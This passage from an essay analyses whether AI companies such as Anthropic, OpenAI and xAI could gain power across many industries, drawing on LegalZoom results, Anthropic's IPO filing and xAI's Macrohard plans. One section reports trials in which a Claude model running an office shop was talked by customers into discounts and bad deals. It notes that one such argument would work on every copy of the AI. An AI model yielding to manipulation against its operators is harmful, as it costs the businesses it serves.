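LegalZoom is the exception, though plugins had little to do with it. In February, LegalZoom (2026) forecast revenue growth of about 8% for the year. In August, it lowered the forecast because customers across the industry were moving away from traditional search engines when they looked for services. Its shares dropped 13.9%, according to StockStory's *LegalZoom’s (NASDAQ:LZ) Q2 CY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). Revenue growth then slowed to 2.6% in the third quarter, according to RTTNews' *LegalZoom.com, Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026), and the company expected fourth-quarter revenue of $190 million to $196 million, compared with $190.3 million a year earlier.

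Someone who wants to register a company may now ask a chatbot how to do it instead of searching Google. The chatbot might explain the steps, or recommend LegalZoom or another service. An AI company can therefore take business from a legal service without offering one. It could do this in every industry at once, since people ask the same assistant about lawyers, plumbers and insurance.

Of everything that happened to these four companies, this most supports the expectation that one company will gain power over many industries. But that would require one assistant to dominate, as Google's search engine did. LegalZoom says it has partnered with "the leading AI companies", and as long as several assistants compete for users, a supplier that one treats badly can still reach customers through the others.

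LegalZoom's one-off purchases were more exposed than its subscriptions. In the second quarter, revenue from one-off purchases fell 1%, while subscription revenue rose 11%. The company credits the rise to price changes and to services that combine AI with human experts. Customers seem more willing to give up a website that fills in forms than a person who can advise them. A much better AI might weaken that preference, but someone would still need to take responsibility for the advice.

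### What does Anthropic sell?

Anthropic mostly sells access to its AI. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes three main products from the company's October 2026 securities filing. Businesses build their own applications on the Claude Platform, programmers use Claude Code, and other office workers use Cowork. A law firm that uses Cowork pays Anthropic and bills its clients as before.

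Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the company expects such payments to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future. By the end of September 2026, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were each spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. So Anthropic has reached many industries within a few years by selling to the companies already in them.

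AI has not yet replaced many staff, at least outside programming. Business users who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month on it, or under $900 a year. That is less than 1% of the $100,000 accountant's salary used earlier, and less than a twentieth of the illustrative $20,000 annual cost of running one AI accountant.

Even this business depends on other companies for its customers. In the first nine months of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its cloud partners, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors the largest cloud companies might favour their own AI models in pricing, placement or access to computing power.

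Anthropic also warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports signs of this. OpenAI cut the price of one of its best models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to various models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April.

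Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money that Vercel's customers spent on models. Many customers evidently use cheap models for most of their work and pay much more for the best one when they need it. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, so it has to keep releasing better models to earn that premium. This fits the view that several companies will share the market, with the leader earning more than the rest while it leads.

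### When the supplier brings out a rival product

Anthropic sells its models to software companies and also makes software that competes with theirs. Anthropic says in the filing that the tools on its platform "are the same ones we use to build our own applications." A start-up that makes an AI assistant for lawyers could therefore end up competing with a product built with the same tools, by a company that doesn't have to pay the retail price for the model.

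By June 2026, Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular industries or kinds of work, according to a report in The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). The first was Claude Code, in February 2025. In May 2026 alone, Anthropic added agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. It used to tell customers before releasing something that might compete with their products, but it no longer always does.

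Thirteen tools in about 15 months is fast by the standards of the companies in the previous section. That pace supports the claim that a company with a general AI can enter another industry cheaply, provided it does so by selling a tool. Anthropic didn't need a licence to practise law to sell software to lawyers. Its new rivals are mainly other makers of AI software, and a law firm gains when two suppliers compete to serve it.

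The software makers have responded by stressing how well their products fit the way an industry works and by letting customers choose among models from several AI companies. If a start-up can send its requests to OpenAI or Google instead, Anthropic risks losing it as a customer. That could be expensive, because Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each.

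Some customers can switch AI suppliers more easily than others. In a survey of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service the next day. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the government's restrictions forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams prepared to lose any supplier "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble". Zapier and Avantra both sell automation software, so they have an interest in the subject. Customers who scramble for a week can still switch within a year, but until they do, their supplier has some power over them.

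When Anthropic released one of its Mythos models in June, it said it would make the model perform worse for customers who used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. Anthropic was apparently more willing to let customers use its best AI to compete with banks or law firms than with Anthropic itself.

### Installing AI inside other companies

A manufacturer that buys access to a model still has to connect the model to its records and decide what the model may do without approval. AI companies have started to provide staff to help with this work. In May 2026, Anthropic set up a company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs to bring Claude into mid-sized businesses. The same month, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with its own group of investors and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and other specialists.

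Investment firms are useful partners because they own businesses in many industries and can introduce the AI company to all of them. This could spread AI across the economy much faster than a company staffed by AI copies could win clients in each industry by itself. But the businesses keep their own customers and licences, and two competing AI companies launched such ventures within weeks of each other. Both facts make it more likely that many companies will share the gains.

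The need for human installers also slows expansion. If 150 specialists work in teams of five and each client takes six months, they can serve 60 clients a year. This limit may not last, since a more capable AI could do much of the installation itself. It would still have to learn unwritten details from the client's staff.

OpenAI moved closer to competing with its customers in December 2025, when it took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accountancy and IT services firms and uses AI to make them more productive. OpenAI agreed to place some of its researchers and engineers in these firms. When a client pays one of the accountancy firms for a tax return, OpenAI now has a share in the profit as well as any fee for the use of its models.

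Through Thrive Holdings, OpenAI gets a share in firms that already have clients and licensed staff. This resembles the route Teece recommends for an inventor who lacks complementary assets, and it fits the argument for one company entering every industry better than any of the plugins do. But Thrive Holdings has to buy the firms one at a time, and it began with only two industries. Any other investor can also buy accountancy firms and rent a similar AI for them.

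### Businesses run by AI

A few experiments have tried to replace a whole company with AI rather than sell AI to it. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. A second trial, with newer models and better tools, largely stopped the losses, though staff could still persuade the AI to agree to bad deals.

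Both trials used models far weaker than today's, so they can't show how well a current model, let alone an AGI, would run a shop. But they do illustrate a problem that a company staffed by copies of one AI would have to solve. An argument that gets a customer a discount from one copy will probably work on all the others, whereas a customer who persuades one human shopkeeper has to start again with the next. The customer can also post the argument online.

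The most ambitious attempt is Macrohard, which Elon Musk announced in August 2025 as a "purely AI software company" built by xAI. Musk reasoned that companies like Microsoft don't manufacture physical goods, so it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI. In March 2026 he described Macrohard as a joint project with his car company, Tesla. xAI's Grok model is designed to direct a second AI that watches a computer screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. Musk said such a system could in principle do the work of entire companies.

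Musk was describing what Macrohard should eventually do, so his statements are evidence of what an AI company hopes to achieve, not of what AI can do now. Even if Macrohard succeeded, it would have Microsoft's skills but not its customers, who have years of documents in Microsoft's formats and staff trained on its programs. Macrohard might win them over by charging much less, but other AI companies could then build their own imitations, and Microsoft could use AI to cut its costs and prices.

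xAI also has a more immediate use for its computers. The chips in Colossus 1, the data centre it agreed to rent to Anthropic, could otherwise have run AI workers for Macrohard. For now, at least, xAI seems to expect more from renting those chips to a competitor than from using them to compete with Microsoft.
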